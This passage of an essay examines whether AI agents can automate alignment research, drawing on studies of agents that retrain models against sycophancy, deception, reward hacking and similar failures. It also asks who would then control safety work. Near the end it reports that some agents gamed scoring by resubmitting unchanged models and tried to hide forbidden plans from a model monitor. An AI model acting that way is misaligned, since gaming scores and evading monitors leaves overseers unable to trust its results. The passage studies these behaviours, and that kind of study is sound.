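Safety researchers are building these agents themselves. Jan Leike, the former co-head of OpenAI's Superalignment team, worked with Wen, Qiu and others on *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study that Anthropic announced in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. They gave agents the single problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. The team wanted such help because they had far more promising ideas than people to work on them, and an occupation with too few members has less reason to fear automation than one with too many.

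Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed in August with a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which tested whether agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour by retraining small models. Four concern honesty: sycophancy, deception, concealing uncertainty and hallucination, which here means making claims that a source does not support. Two concern attacks: jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model is reading. The others are privacy violations, social bias, power seeking and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the measure of success.

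For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could read one another's results and build on them. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or to train on the tests.

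Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score it closed. A method that raises a model's score from 40 to 85 out of 100 gains 45 of the 60 available points, or three-quarters of the gap. They used three to five tests for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it made no progress on one of them. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

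According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading method for each failure also improved the model's score on a test the agents had not been told about. The methods chosen for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years spent up to eight hours each devising a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, excluding the training chips, while the researchers were paid $150.

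Neither Anthropic nor Chen and colleagues treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test their ideas and try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved on the original model and passed the check for damage. But an agent whose first attempt made a model worse at mathematics could fix the problem within the hour. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky.

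The headline figures for deception exaggerate the difference further. Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. Comparing the best methods is more useful, because a research team would normally use its best idea. Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one, which must therefore have closed well over half the gap.

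It is harder for human researchers to dismiss Chen and colleagues' finding that agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that started from a human idea. The agents still relied on human knowledge, because all of them began with the published literature. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used a single published approach. When the team removed the literature survey from one run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. The agents were applying abstractions that human researchers had already published, and an idea from one more researcher added little.

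### Two rejected papers

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when nobody had defined success in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles a model's training data. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper on each question, and members of the original teams reviewed the results.

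They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and had also surveyed the literature. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues polled beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

The agents' judgement was poor. They started with hypotheses that resembled the original authors', but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both runs ended with more than half the money unspent. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed one of the papers, objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after a few had failed.

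Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them hard to please. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research.

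The two studies are compatible, and Abbott's division of professional work helps explain why. Chen's agents received a finished diagnosis, with a named fault and tests to measure it, and had to find a treatment. Each mistake lost them only half an hour, so they could reason by exclusion, trying one method after another. The agents in the other study had to decide which facts mattered and what would count as an answer. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty in safety research, because some faults may appear only when a model works for days, and an agent could not run hundreds of trials on those.

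Abbott also assumed that commodities could not change themselves. That is no longer quite true, because one AI model has done a fair part of the work of correcting its successor. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model, before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best data had closed 65 per cent of the gap across the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. The score probably overstates the result, since it came from the same kind of audit whose results Sonnet had been trying to improve.

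### Too much to review

Developers already use models for much of the technical work of building new ones. Anthropic says that Claude writes 80 per cent of its code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card does not mention this. Both claims come from the companies themselves, and neither shows how much of the safety work the models do.

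Jurisdiction depends less on how much work models do than on how people check it. People might examine each result and reject some, as the oncologists do, or approve nearly everything because there is too much to read. The Next Web reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by mid-2026. A company in that position can let a model do the reviewing, or it can keep the decision with people by hiring more reviewers or slowing down, both of which cost more.

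### Expertise between people

In *Relational Expertise*, Pakarinen and Huising (2025) argue from a review of field studies that people produce, apply and recognise expertise through their dealings with one another. A doctor's skill, on this account, includes getting a patient to mention the symptom that matters and persuading a colleague to act on it. They reject the view, usual in forecasts that machines will replace professionals, that expertise is something a person has and a machine could acquire. They conclude that AI tools will become part of the relationships through which people exercise expertise, rather than simply replace or serve the professions.

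The agents whose papers were rejected had read the literature and could run the experiments, but they had not learned from colleagues what a good paper requires, and they handled criticism badly. Responsible-AI staff also relied on knowledge of the people they worked with, because they had to know which engineer to persuade and when. If an agent found a serious fault in a model, somebody would still have to convince the product team.

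Chen's study complicates Pakarinen and Huising's argument that expertise is relational, because its agents also learned from one another. They posted results to a shared forum, and when it was removed in one run, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If agents can produce part of what we call expertise by exchanging results, then the fact that expertise is relational does not guarantee a place for people. People still control recognition, because a board or a court has to decide whose word to accept, and neither has yet agreed to accept an agent's. The argument is therefore better at explaining authority than at showing what machines cannot do.

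### Who would gain control

Safety staff might become supervisors, and a single researcher could oversee more experiments than a whole team used to run. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine the best ones. This would be the delegation Abbott described, in which experts give up a technique and keep the theory.

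An oncologist can look at the outlines for each patient, but Chen's agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to check by rerunning them. So Opus 4.8, the model that proposed the methods, also approved the code in advance and looked for cheating afterwards. It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheats became a reported method. But the count of 39 excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

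Control could instead pass to whoever owns the models and the computing power. In 2023 Leike's team needed compute to run its experiments. If agents do the research, compute also determines how many researchers a team has, and an executive can shrink a safety team by cutting its compute without dismissing anyone. The company also decides which outsiders can use its best research agents, as Kirgis and colleagues found.

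The technique may spread widely, because Anthropic has published the software for running its automated researchers, and the main experiments used small, openly available models. A university or an evaluator like METR could repeat those experiments. But only Anthropic could have supplied an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. Outsiders may therefore be able to invent treatments that only the developer can try on the models that matter most.

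Safety staff who lost control in this way might keep their jobs. *Let me explain* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karacic, 2025) studied experts who could no longer overrule an AI system's decisions but still had to present them to clients. A head of safety could similarly have to explain to journalists why a model was safe, relying on research she had no power to reject.

The evidence so far points most strongly to a third possibility, that judging the results becomes the task people compete for. Chen's agents needed people to choose the tests, and the rejected papers needed people who knew what a good answer looked like. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026) argues that automated research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A developer would then wrongly believe it had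 made its next model safe.

People may not keep the work of judging research either. The AI reviewers in Kirgis's study found many of the same faults as the human experts, although they gave serious and minor faults about equal weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it, but they cannot be sure, because both papers were bad and the reviewers might have rejected good ones too. Chen and colleagues also want to automate part of the diagnosis. One system would predict new kinds of failure, and another would turn a few examples of a failure into a test. Carrigan had already warned that generative AI can both direct work and carry it out, which would leave experts with only the cases that had gone badly wrong.

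Product managers, security staff and outside evaluators could all claim to judge automated safety research, just as biologists and executives share the job of judging dangerous-capability tests. Safety researchers' best claim is that they know how a good score can mislead. Chen and colleagues applied this knowledge when they kept one test hidden from the agents and limited their claims. Anthropic published the study on its blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title omits "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". If safety researchers had real jurisdiction over such results, a developer would sometimes give up an automated fix with excellent scores because safety researchers did not believe the scores.
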